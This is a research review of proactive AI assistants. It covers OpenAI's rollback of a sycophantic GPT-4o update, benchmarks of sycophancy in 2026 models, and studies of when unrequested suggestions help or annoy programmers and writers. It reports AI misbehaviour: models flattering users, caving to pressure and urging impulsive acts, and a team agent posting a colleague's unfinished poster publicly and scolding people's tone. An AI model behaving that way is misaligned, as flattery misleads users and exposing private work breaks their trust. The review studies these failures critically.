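In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly because users had liked it in tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update rolled out to all users on 24 and 25 April. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

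OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of replies that users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

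OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases when testers raised serious concerns, even if the numbers looked good.

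This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't measure how much each change contributed, but it shows that satisfied test users can mislead a developer. The makers of a proactive assistant would face the same problem if they judged or trained it by how many of its suggestions people accept.

### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Current models are still sycophantic, but their scores vary greatly with the test. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and pushed for a preferred answer. Models failed for faults such as giving in without good reason, weighing the evidence unfairly or exaggerating praise. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) instead counted how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation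 Framework* (2026) rated how strongly ten models validated people who described conflicts at work or in their personal lives.

| Test | Least sycophantic | Most sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| *FIGS*, share of conversations failed | Grok 4.6 (26.2%), GPT-6 Astra (27.4%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (64.4%) |
| *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, share of topics with a reversal | Gemini 3 Flash (5.3%) | Mistral 7B (55.7%) |
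| *Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, average rating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 (all above 4.3) |

The Gemini models at the two ends of the table are different versions, but Ye and colleagues found the same contradiction between two older tests. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in the test where users disputed facts and the least sycophantic in the one where they wanted advice about their lives.

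Pulipaka and colleagues' failure rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because they wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. Anthropic studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of them, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

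Pressure from the user accounts for many of the failures in *FIGS*. On average, models gave in to pressure in 33% of the conversations, weighed evidence unfairly in 18%, and gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. A proactive assistant sends its first message before the user can push back, so that message may be less sycophantic than these scores suggest, unless the assistant already knows the user's views from stored memories.

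Instructions can reduce sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the models also became colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had told it about their feelings or situation, or overrode their choices, in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 15.5%, up from 0.9%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth lowered the sycophancy rate to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra without making the models colder. The researchers had adjusted these instructions to suit their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

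Models have shown little sign of general improvement since the GPT-4o episode. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend in either direction.

### How to test unrequested suggestions

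No published experiment appears to measure sycophancy in unrequested suggestions. *ProactBench* (2026) comes closest, using 198 synthetic dialogues to test whether a model notices what the user has not said. People preferred responses written to show this behaviour in 80% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. But their preference can't show whether the model raised the most important need or just one that was pleasant to hear.

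An experiment could change Helen's wishes but not the facts, as in the test of advice about her flight. In one version of her files she is eager to open the café, in another she is reluctant, and in a third she expresses no preference. Each version would contain equally important facts for and against the plan, such as a £10,000 grant she could apply for and a £10,000 repair missing from her budget. The researchers would record which facts the assistant raised without being asked, and compare its praise of the plan with independent experts' opinion.

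Suppose the assistant mentions the grant to the eager Helen in 80% of trials and the repair in 50%. This 30-point gap wouldn't prove sycophancy, because the assistant might consider grants more urgent than repairs, whatever the user wants. If the gap were only 5 points for the Helen without a preference, enthusiasm would account for the other 25 points.

The researchers should also ask the assistant directly whether the plan has any problems. If it usually mentions the repair when asked but seldom does otherwise, it can find the problem, and its silence has some other cause. If it misses the repair in both cases, the silence is probably an ordinary missed need.

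To test for needless prolongation, researchers could instead compare an assistant trained to increase return visits with an otherwise identical one. Judges would mark the point at which Helen's task was finished and rate how useful each later suggestion was to her. If the assistant trained to increase return visits made more suggestions after that point, and the judges rated them less useful, the training would be the likely cause.

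Researchers could measure how far satisfaction misleads by asking participants to rate each suggestion when it arrives and again once they know the consequences. The task would have to be practical for a study, such as preparing a job application or a travel budget with a hidden flaw that comes to light within days. Ratings of sycophantic suggestions should then fall further than those of accurate ones.

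## Timing and frequency of suggestions in studies of programmers

An accurate and candid suggestion can still do harm if it arrives at the wrong moment or is one of too many. Researchers have studied this most closely among programmers. An assistant inside the code editor can read most of a programmer's work directly, so it has to guess less than one that relies on a calendar or a camera. The editor can also record every pause and what the programmer does with each suggestion. Researchers can then count how many tests the finished code passes, while they have no comparable test for suggestions such as where to eat on holiday.

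Programmers can also need a long time to recover from an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites research in which they took 10 to 15 minutes when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. At that rate, a suggestion that saves five minutes of typing could easily waste more time than it saves. The paper warns, however, that such figures may not apply to messages that a programmer can leave until later.

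### How often to suggest

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of their assistant with 65 students, who solved Python problems such as adding features to an online shop or analysing a year of sales figures. In random order, each student spent 20 minutes with one of the proactive versions and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that responded only when prompted. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o.

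The standard version showed three suggestions at a time. It waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or chat message. It offered debugging help as soon as the student ran code that produced an error. A second version could also preview a suggestion as a change in the student's code. The "persistent" version had no preview, showed five suggestions at a time and cut the 20-second gap to five seconds.

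| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 90% |
| Standard with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The increases are uncertain by five or six points either way, so the differences between the three versions may be due to chance. Students' opinions of the versions differed much more clearly. Although students generally passed more tests with the persistent version, about half of those who tried it did not prefer it to a chatbot that never interrupted them. They often described the persistent version as "distracting" and "annoying".

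With the persistent version, students opened more suggestions per task than with the standard one (an average of 9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, but the extra suggestions may have taken up attention without contributing much.

Chen and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment doesn't establish that people dislike frequent suggestions. The persistent version waited less, showed more suggestions each time, and lacked some of the instructions that guided the model in the standard version, so its suggestions may also have been worse. The students' complaints about being interrupted point to frequency, but the experiment can't show whether a longer wait, a shorter list or better instructions would have been enough to satisfy them.

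Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, isolated the effect of the delay more successfully. Nine experienced developers used the researchers' code completion tool for about two months. In the first phase, the tool made a suggestion after every keystroke, and the developers accepted 4.9% of 5,460 suggestions. In the second phase, it waited between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and they accepted 15.4%. In the third phase, the delay depended on how many suggestions the developer had recently accepted, and they accepted 18.6%.

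In the first phase, the developers dismissed 8.3% of suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read them. This share fell to 1.1% with the fixed delays and 0.3% with the adaptive one. Most of the improvement therefore came from delaying suggestions by about a second.

The phases ran one after another instead of in random order, so the developers may also have got better at using the tool, or moved on to work that suited it. It is unclear whether they lost anything useful. They accepted 267 suggestions in the first phase and about 190 in each of the others, but the first phase collected more data, so the totals are not comparable.

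Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that its new completion model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the company seems to have cut suggestions without reducing the number that programmers accept, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. These are the company's own figures, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of value because, as GitHub's *The road to better completions* notes, a heavy focus on it can favour many short and simple suggestions.

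No single frequency is likely to suit everyone. Several students in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to turn the suggestions off or change how often they appeared. But students also sometimes pressed a button to get suggestions before the assistant offered any, on average 1.7 times per task with the standard version and 2.9 times with the preview. The same assistant could therefore offer suggestions too often at some points and too slowly at others.

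### Efficiency and disruption

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the proactive assistants had access to the student's code, but the ordinary chatbot did not. One student called the chatbot "pretty useless" because it had no information about what they were trying to do. Some of the 12% to 18% improvement must therefore have come from access to the code, and a chatbot that could read the code but responded only to questions might have done nearly as well.

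Such a chatbot would still have missed some needs. The instructions asked students to write tests for their code, but on the tasks where testing mattered most, 13.3% did so with the ordinary chatbot and 33.3% with the proactive assistants. Students also said the proactive assistants pointed out spelling errors and improvements they would not have known to ask about.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared requested and unrequested help more fairly. Eighteen computer science students each completed three small projects, such as an event scheduler, with three different interfaces to GPT-4. One interface only answered requests. Another, CodeGhost, also sent messages and edited the code unprompted. The full system, Codellaborator, did the same but showed what it was doing through a second cursor that moved around the file with a label such as "Thinking...". It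 also allowed conversations to be attached to particular lines of code.

| | Requests only | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to take in a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the assistant was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students rated all three interfaces as similarly aware of their actions, so access to the code probably explains less of the difference here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

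Students took in unrequested help more quickly, and several felt more productive with it, but they didn't finish sooner. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the interfaces. One likely reason is that the proactive assistants gave people more to read. Multiplying the average time per response by the number of recorded responses gives about 5.6 minutes of reading and checking per task with help only on request, 6.7 minutes with CodeGhost and 5.4 minutes with Codellaborator, so the shorter time per response saved almost no time overall.

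Pu and colleagues conclude that showing the assistant's activity made it less disruptive. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference in disruption between CodeGhost and Codellaborator was not statistically significant. Some students liked seeing which part of the file the assistant was working on, while others found the moving cursor distracting. Both proactive interfaces were clearly more disruptive than the one that waited for requests.

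In a field study by Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, professional developers seemed to respond faster to unrequested help than to help they had requested. Fifteen developers used ProAIDE, an experimental assistant in JetBrains' Fleet code editor, in their normal work for five days. They took an average of 45 seconds to act on a proactive suggestion and 101 seconds to act on a requested one.

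This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kuo and colleagues measured the time from when a suggestion appeared until the developer accepted or copied it, so they left out suggestions that developers read and rejected. Bad suggestions from a proactive assistant could therefore waste a lot of time without affecting the 45-second average. The requested suggestions also included more example snippets, which developers had to adapt (42%, compared with 15% of the proactive ones). The rest were mostly patches, which the editor could apply directly. Developers may also save their requests for harder problems, which take longer to think about regardless of who raises them.

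Two-thirds of the developers felt ProAIDE's suggestions helped them finish tasks faster. Kuo and colleagues did not measure how long the tasks took or whether the code improved, because privacy rules kept them from collecting the code.

### Task boundaries

A task boundary is the point when someone has finished one piece of work and not yet started the next. Earlier research on interruptions found that mental workload drops at these points. A programmer in the middle of writing a function has to remember how its parts fit together, and an interruption may make them forget some of this. After finishing the function they have less to forget, so a suggestion doesn't have to be as useful to justify interrupting them.

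Kuo and colleagues added a trigger of this kind after watching seven developers use an early prototype. One developer said they separate writing code from improving it, and want a review only once the code feels ready. The final version of ProAIDE therefore offered a review after each commit, when a developer saves a set of finished changes to the project's history. It also offered help when a developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction or rejected an edit the AI had proposed. In each case it first showed a small notice, because the developers had found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself.

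Pu and colleagues used a different set of triggers in their two proactive interfaces. The table compares how often people engaged with the help that followed each study's main triggers. Engaging meant opening the suggestion in ProAIDE, but in Pu and colleagues' study it meant something closer to using the help, such as replying to the assistant or adopting its change.

| What the programmer had just done | Study | Engagement rate |
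|---|---|---|
| Pasted several lines of code | Pu and colleagues | 73% |
| Written a comment in the code | Pu and colleagues | 69% |
| Run the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% |
| Committed changes | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| Given the AI an unclear instruction | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
| Declined an edit by the AI | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

Kuo and colleagues recorded 229 interventions, of which 155 followed a commit, only 35 followed unclear instructions and 39 followed declined edits, so the difference between 52% and 46% could easily be chance. The poor result after declined edits is more convincing, especially since developers actively dismissed 62% of those offers. Many already knew what they wanted to do next by then, even though a declined edit looks like a sign that the developer still needs help. One said that the follow-up felt "like advertisement". A few appreciated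 that ProAIDE carried their failed request over to the chat panel, which saved them from explaining it again.

Timing may not be the only reason suggestions did better after commits. The notice after a commit appeared in the upper-right corner of the window, whereas the other two appeared near the cursor, where they were harder to work around. ProAIDE also concentrated on code quality, which is a more natural subject for finished code than for code someone is still trying to make work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where students were racing to pass tests, five of the six suggestions that students explicitly rejected concerned efficiency or code structure.

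Good timing can persuade programmers to open a suggestion, but it can't make the suggestion better. Only four participants (27%) called ProAIDE's suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the review after a commit merely summarised the changes and presented the summary as suggestions.

Engagement rates stayed stable over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as evidence that the suggestions were useful beyond their novelty. However, the number of computers on which developers actively used ProAIDE fell from 18 to 8. If the developers who found it annoying stopped first, those who remained would keep the rates stable even as the assistant lost most of its users. Some may also have stopped for unrelated reasons, such as a change of project. A five-day study can't show whether developers would put up with a notice after every commit for a year.

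Pu and colleagues consider task boundaries the most effective of their principles for timing, but their data only partly support this. The assistant intervened most often at one such boundary, when a student finished a block of code such as a loop or a function, and students ignored about half of those interventions. Many of the messages only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed anything else. Interventions made when a student wrote a comment, which isn't necessarily a task boundary, had one of the highest engagement rates.

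The successful triggers also gave the assistant something specific to respond to, such as pasted code, a question in a comment, a program's output or a finished commit. People may be more willing to listen at a boundary in their work, but the assistant still needs something worth telling them. Comments were a risky trigger, though, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and were surprised when the assistant treated them as instructions.

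The stage of the work also seems to matter. Pu and colleagues counted 55 disruptions, which were unhelpful interventions that drew students away from their work. The largest number, 18, occurred while students were implementing their plans, and they conclude that people want to be left alone at this stage. But implementation accounted for 38% of all interactions and 33% of the disruptions, so disruptions were not disproportionately common then. Debugging and improving existing code together made up 32% of the interactions but only 9% of the disruptions.

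The other 32 disruptions (58%) happened while students were mainly reading code, planning and tidying up, although these periods produced only 30% of the interactions. One student's session with CodeGhost included six disruptions, mostly during small edits to organise the code. Interruptions may therefore be least welcome when people are working out what to do or making changes that need no help, and most welcome when something has visibly gone wrong. These are small numbers from one study, but they are a reason not to treat all the time between boundaries as equally sensitive.

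### Pauses

Coding assistants need a rule for how long a programmer must stop typing before a suggestion appears. The right length depends on what the pause is meant to indicate. Al Awad and colleagues wanted only to avoid interrupting someone who was about to press the next key. They estimated the usual gaps between keystrokes and found that 97% were shorter than about 1.1 seconds while developers wrote code and 1.3 seconds while they debugged it. Waiting a little over a second is therefore enough for a completion that disappears if the programmer keeps typing.

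Chen and colleagues' assistant waited five seconds because it offered longer suggestions in a chat panel. They chose this figure after watching only four people. They also made the assistant discard its suggestions if the student resumed coding before the language model finished generating them. Otherwise, a slow model can make a well-timed suggestion arrive at a bad moment.

A longer pause is harder to interpret. Pu and colleagues assumed that an idle programmer either had attention to spare or was stuck, so their assistant offered help after 30 seconds without activity. Each time a student ignored the offer, it waited 30 seconds longer. But students said that during long pauses they were usually designing the code or working through a problem, so the assistant interrupted them when they were thinking hardest. Even when stuck, they preferred to try for themselves before asking for help.

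In coding studies, the effect of a suggestion's timing is hard to separate from that of its content. An assistant that waits for a commit has finished code to comment on, while one that comments during a pause may have only half a function. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, avoided this problem by using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide vehicles around a crowded grid to free a red car.

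Sixty-six people each solved five puzzles in one of three groups. The first group could press a button to have an AI make some of the moves. The second group set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in whenever they had been inactive for that long. The third group had no help. In both groups with help, the same program calculated the shortest solution from the current position and played the next moves, so the help was equally good. Players started each puzzle with three dollars and lost one cent per second and five cents per AI move, and their bonus depended on what was left.

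Players used similar amounts of help with the button and the timer, and made similar progress. Neither group got significantly further than players without help, although both groups' moves were more precise. On a seven-point scale, players with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 on average, compared with 4.1 for players with the button. They also rated the quality and amount of help higher, at 4.8 compared with 3.8.

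Neither of these differences was statistically significant until Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help a player had used or how much progress they had made. Such adjustments can mislead, because the timer may have affected how much help people used. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people prefer automatic help to requested help, but it does count against the idea that they always dislike automatic help.

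The timer also differed from a typical proactive assistant because players chose the delay themselves and knew what would happen when it ran out, so they had agreed to the interruption in advance. One player described the help as "a gentle nudge". Another, who had the button, wished the AI would offer a suggestion after a period without a decision. But 10 of the 12 players who had no help and planned their moves carefully said they would rather ask for it.

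The players with the button were inactive for an average of 4.7 seconds before asking for help, and a typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of their other pauses in the same puzzle. A long pause was therefore a sign that someone wanted help. But in a puzzle with 60 ordinary pauses, about five would have been even longer, so a timer set to that length would sometimes have interrupted a player who was only thinking.

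In programming, a long pause is probably a weaker sign that someone is stuck. Rush Hour players were penalized for every second of thought, so they had a reason not to pause for long unless they were stuck. A programmer may stop typing for two minutes because they are designing something, reading documentation in another window or making coffee. A message sent during a pause won't interrupt their typing, but the pause is weak evidence that they need help.

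### Errors and background agents

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should offer help when a programmer makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues' assistant offered help as soon as someone ran code that produced an error. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that treats many errors, rapid typing and frequent corrections as reasons to withhold suggestions. Al Awad and colleagues made their tool wait longer when developers were debugging, but Pu and colleagues found few disruptions at that stage.

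These choices may be compatible. A programmer who has just run a program has stopped to look at the result, and the error message gives the assistant something definite to explain. While still writing, a programmer may be about to fix all five errors in half-written code, and a completion that appears in the middle of a line would get in the way. This suggests that the assistant should respond when the program is run rather than whenever the code contains errors. However, while three of Pu and colleagues' students welcomed help after an error, two feared that it would complicate their debugging.

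The question has become more pressing as coding agents start work by themselves. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* reviewed the public documentation of five such products in May 2026, including Cursor Automations, Claude Code Routines and Google's Jules. Most could run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a change to the project on GitHub. The paper found no documentation that any of the five estimated how disruptive a message would be, or treated staying silent as a deliberate choice.

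The event that prompts an agent's suggestion may come at a bad time for the programmer. When an automatic check fails, for example, the agent has something specific to report, but the programmer may be halfway through an unrelated function. In an example from the paper, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. The agent should stay silent at first, because the programmer is dealing with an urgent fault elsewhere. It should speak later, when the programmer starts changing the checkout code and the team has agreed to make the switch that week.

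The paper proposes an experiment that would compare three policies: showing every problem the agent finds, showing problems only after a period of inactivity, and showing them only when the agent estimates that an interruption is worthwhile. The agent would also record the suggestions it withheld, so that researchers could look for missed needs. This would test the policies as a whole, but the first would almost certainly produce more messages than the other two. To measure the effect of timing alone, researchers would have to show programmers the same suggestions equally often, either at task boundaries or at random moments, which none of these studies did.

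Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence favours holding back most suggestions until the programmer commits changes or runs the program, and then showing a few at once. Waiting about a second before showing an inline completion is sensible, but an assistant shouldn't start a conversation just because of a longer pause, unless the programmer has asked it to offer help after one. It should make few suggestions, even if more would get slightly more work done, because programmers may turn off an assistant that makes too many. An agent should still interrupt for something that can't wait, such as a command about to delete the wrong database.

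## Why people resent correct help they did not ask for

People can dislike an unrequested suggestion even when it is correct and comes at a convenient moment. Suppose Helen has just finished the slides for a client presentation and is about to go to lunch. Her assistant offers to rewrite the summary slide, and its version would be clearer. The offer doesn't interrupt her work, but it may still annoy her because it seems to mean that her slide wasn't good enough.

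Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, attribute this resentment to self-threat, the feeling that an offer of help calls one's competence or independence into question. Many people take pride in doing their job well and without assistance. An unrequested offer can come across as a judgment of their work, whereas someone who asks for help has already decided that they need it and learns nothing new about their abilities from receiving it.

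Good help could make this worse. Harari and Amir cite research by Diebel and colleagues in which proactive AI support made people less confident in their own competence, particularly when the AI showed a lot of knowledge.

### Two experiments with imagined help

Harari and Amir tested their explanation by asking 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help and that it had agreed. Others read that a message from ChatGPT had popped up while they were working, offering to suggest ideas if they uploaded their data. In two other versions, the helper was a colleague called Taylor. They all then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The table shows the average ratings, apparently on seven-point scales.

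| Helper | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |

When ChatGPT was the helper, self-threat rose from 2.37 to 2.70, a statistically significant but small increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether participants had requested the help explained less than 1% of the variation in self-threat with ChatGPT, and about 6% across the whole experiment. Most people did not feel very threatened in any version of the experiment.

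Unrequested help from a colleague raised self-threat by one point compared with requested help, three times the increase for ChatGPT. The difference arose mainly because asking a colleague for help was hardly threatening. Harari and Amir suggest that asking colleagues is easier because they do each other favours and expect to return them, and that this doesn't carry over to software.

Self-threat probably explains only part of people's reluctance to accept help. Each additional point of self-threat was associated with a 0.42-point drop in willingness, so the 0.33-point increase in self-threat for ChatGPT would account for about 0.14 of the 0.52-point drop in willingness. Participants were also about as willing to accept unrequested help from Taylor as requested help from ChatGPT, even though they found Taylor's help more threatening. Some may have disliked the interruption or preferred to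 work with a person.

The second experiment tested whether it helps if the assistant asks first. Another 571 workers imagined the same task with PPointAI, a fictional assistant built into PowerPoint. Average self-threat was 2.47 when they had requested the help, 2.93 when PPointAI offered help and asked whether to proceed, and 2.84 when it had already produced a draft presentation without asking. These differences were again small, and the version people read explained about 2% of the variation.

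Asking first therefore did not reduce self-threat. The difference between 2.93 and 2.84 could easily be chance, and the results are consistent with a benefit of at most about 0.2 points. Asking would protect Helen from an unwanted change to her slides, but the question itself implies that they need work. However, the offer required people to upload their data, while the finished draft required nothing of them, and this extra work may have offset some of the benefit of asking.

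Participants imagined the situation and saw no actual help, so they were reacting to the message alone. Some might have felt relief if they had received a good draft the night before a deadline. Harari and Amir measured only what people said they would do. They also point out that the task was a presentation, which other people will judge, and that this may have made the threat seem greater than it would for a private or routine task.

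### Ownership of the work

Studies in which people used proactive assistants had more mixed results. The five below show which kinds of unrequested help people resented, though they did not use Harari and Amir's questions about self-threat.

In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people interested in fiction to write story outlines. A second participant, hidden from the writer, played the AI. They watched the writer through a webcam and chose suggestions to send to a sidebar, mostly from a language model's drafts. In one 45-minute session, each suggestion was a next sentence that the writer could add with a click. In the other, each was a question about where the plot might go.

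Writers felt more autonomy and ownership when the suggestions were questions than when they were finished sentences. They also found the questions more mentally demanding and felt more hurried. Both kinds of suggestion appeared in the same sidebar, so the difference probably comes from their content. A finished sentence does part of the writing that a question leaves to the writer.

Writers also reported less autonomy in sessions where they accepted more suggestions. Accepting help may have weakened their feeling of control, or writers who already felt less in control may have accepted more. Satisfaction was highest when the AI contributed a moderate amount. A developer therefore can't assume that people who accept many suggestions are happy with their part in the work.

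The suggestions may have helped writers who were stuck. On average, people typed 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did over the whole session. But the hidden helpers often sent suggestions during pauses, and writers would probably have sped up after many of those pauses anyway.

People differ in which parts of the work they want to keep for themselves. One of Yin and colleagues' writers said that ownership lay mainly in the idea, even if the AI had completed some of the text. Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), *AToM CoWriter*, describes a writing assistant that guesses from typing pauses, deletions and cursor movements what kind of help a writer needs. One participant liked its help with phrasing, but merely seeing unrequested ideas for the story's theme felt as if "my territory was invaded".

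These views need not conflict with the finding that writers felt more ownership of their work when given questions about the plot than when given finished sentences. Yin and colleagues' sentences also moved the plot forward, so a writer who accepted one accepted an idea along with the wording. The questions suggested a direction but left the writer to decide what happened.

One person's feeling that their territory was invaded doesn't mean that people generally feel they have lost their story. In one of Yoshida and colleagues' experiments, 11 engineers each wrote one short story with AToM CoWriter's unrequested suggestions and another with an ordinary chat assistant. Their sense of ownership was not significantly lower with the unrequested suggestions. One of them explained, "It's me who accepts, chooses, and fixes the weird parts". With only 11 people, the experiment could have missed a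 drop that wasn't large. Most participants were also new to writing stories, so they had little reputation as authors to defend. They might have reacted differently to similar help with their code.

The point of a game is to do the work oneself. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested PEARL, an assistant for a puzzle game that teaches players to coordinate computer processes running at the same time. Ten people with computer science degrees played the game. Four objected to PEARL's interruptions, but they seldom objected to the advice itself, and several of the same players liked its explanations when they had asked for them. One complained that PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it".

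Other players said that unrequested help spoiled the fun. A correct answer can spoil it more than a wrong one because it solves the puzzle for them. Players can resent this without doubting their own competence, so self-threat is not the only reason people turn down good help. One of the engineers who used AToM CoWriter felt the same about writing, saying that "the thought process itself has value".

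PEARL's advice had faults too. One player found its replies repetitive, and another received a message about a piece they had already removed from the board. The players' complaints about interruptions are therefore better evidence about unrequested help than their overall opinion of PEARL is.

### The ease of ignoring a suggestion

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Sixteen employees of a large software company used an experimental text editor for a week, mostly for essays, personal pieces and work documents. They set up "partners" with particular roles, such as finding evidence for a claim, and described when each one should step in.

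A partner first appeared as a small tag beside the text. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded and disappeared after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked on the tag, the partner briefly described what the writer seemed to be doing and asked a question that might help. The partner changed the text only when the writer told it to.

Participants received 1,100 interventions over 66 writing sessions averaging 17 minutes, or about one a minute, and ignored 58% of them. They still rated the partners' help an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. A low engagement rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant annoys its users. People seem able to tolerate frequent interventions if ignoring them takes no effort.

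A writer who ignores a tag also avoids any criticism, since the tag shows the partner's name but not its comments. Helen might find it easier to ignore a small tag marked "Summary" than an offer to rewrite her slide.

PEARL was much harder to ignore. It sent a message each time a player made a new link between two parts of the board, with no minimum interval. One player said that it gave feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates". The messages were on by default, though players could turn them off in a sidebar. Five of the ten players minimised PEARL or stopped using it. Average frustration was 56.5 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for a tool that displayed other players' solutions. Li and colleagues note that the tools differed in many other ways, so the interruptions may not account for the whole difference.

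AToM CoWriter had no pop-ups and marked new suggestions with a red dot, but some writers said that even the dot made them feel pressed for time. This is likely because an unread mark looks like a task, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tags disappeared by themselves. One writer called AToM CoWriter "meddlesome" for acting on its own, but was also glad that it was thinking in the background, and described this as "a very selfish feeling".

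Yoshida and colleagues propose that people find unrequested suggestions easier to reject because they put no effort into getting them. Someone who has spent two minutes writing a request may feel they ought to use the answer. AToM CoWriter also showed requested and unrequested suggestions in the same place, so writers often couldn't tell which was which. This confusion might reduce self-threat, since people are less likely to take a suggestion as a judgement if they think they asked for it. But it would also make it harder to notice how much the assistant was steering their work.

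The week-long trial is only weak evidence against Harari and Amir's findings, because the writers had agreed to the help in advance. One writer said they knew themselves well enough to predict their difficulties, and had designed partners around those difficulties. When such a partner points out a weakness, it is doing what the writer asked. The players who set their own timer for help in the Rush Hour experiment had made a similar choice. The trial also had no comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to leave out confidential work, which probably excluded much of the writing that mattered most to their careers.

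The partners' questions helped writers feel in control, as Yin and colleagues' results would suggest. But a question is not much use to someone who lacks the knowledge to answer it. One participant said that if she had missed something because she didn't know about it, the assistant had to tell her what it was. If Helen's slides leave out a new regulation, asking her whether they cover everything the client needs would protect her pride but wouldn't help her fix the slides.

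### Help in front of colleagues

An assistant can embarrass people by speaking up in front of others. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a 2026 paper by Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google, describes an agent that did this. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used the agent over five months. It could read team chats and shared documents, comment on them, report software bugs, propose meetings and message people privately. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

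One participant had been working on a poster that was not ready to show anyone. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished poster for the whole team to see. The link was correct and relevant to the conversation. It would have done no harm in a private message to the participant.

Help is also harder to ignore when other people can see it being offered. The agent sometimes mistook a lively discussion for a disagreement and suggested that the people involved meet to resolve it. One participant pointed out that this created a "social obligation", because someone then had to decline to meet a colleague, even though neither of them had wanted the meeting. Helen can ignore a private offer, but if the assistant makes it in the team's chat, her colleagues will see it and may wonder why she hasn't replied.

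The offer would also show her colleagues that the assistant had flagged her slide as needing work. This might increase self-threat, though Qadri et al. didn't measure that. The poster incident was mainly a breach of confidence, and the participant may have felt exposed without feeling incompetent.

Private messages could be unwelcome too. The agent wrote to people about their tone, in one case after it took a sarcastic joke seriously. One participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. Others moved sensitive conversations to chats the agent couldn't read. But another participant appreciated being told privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan.

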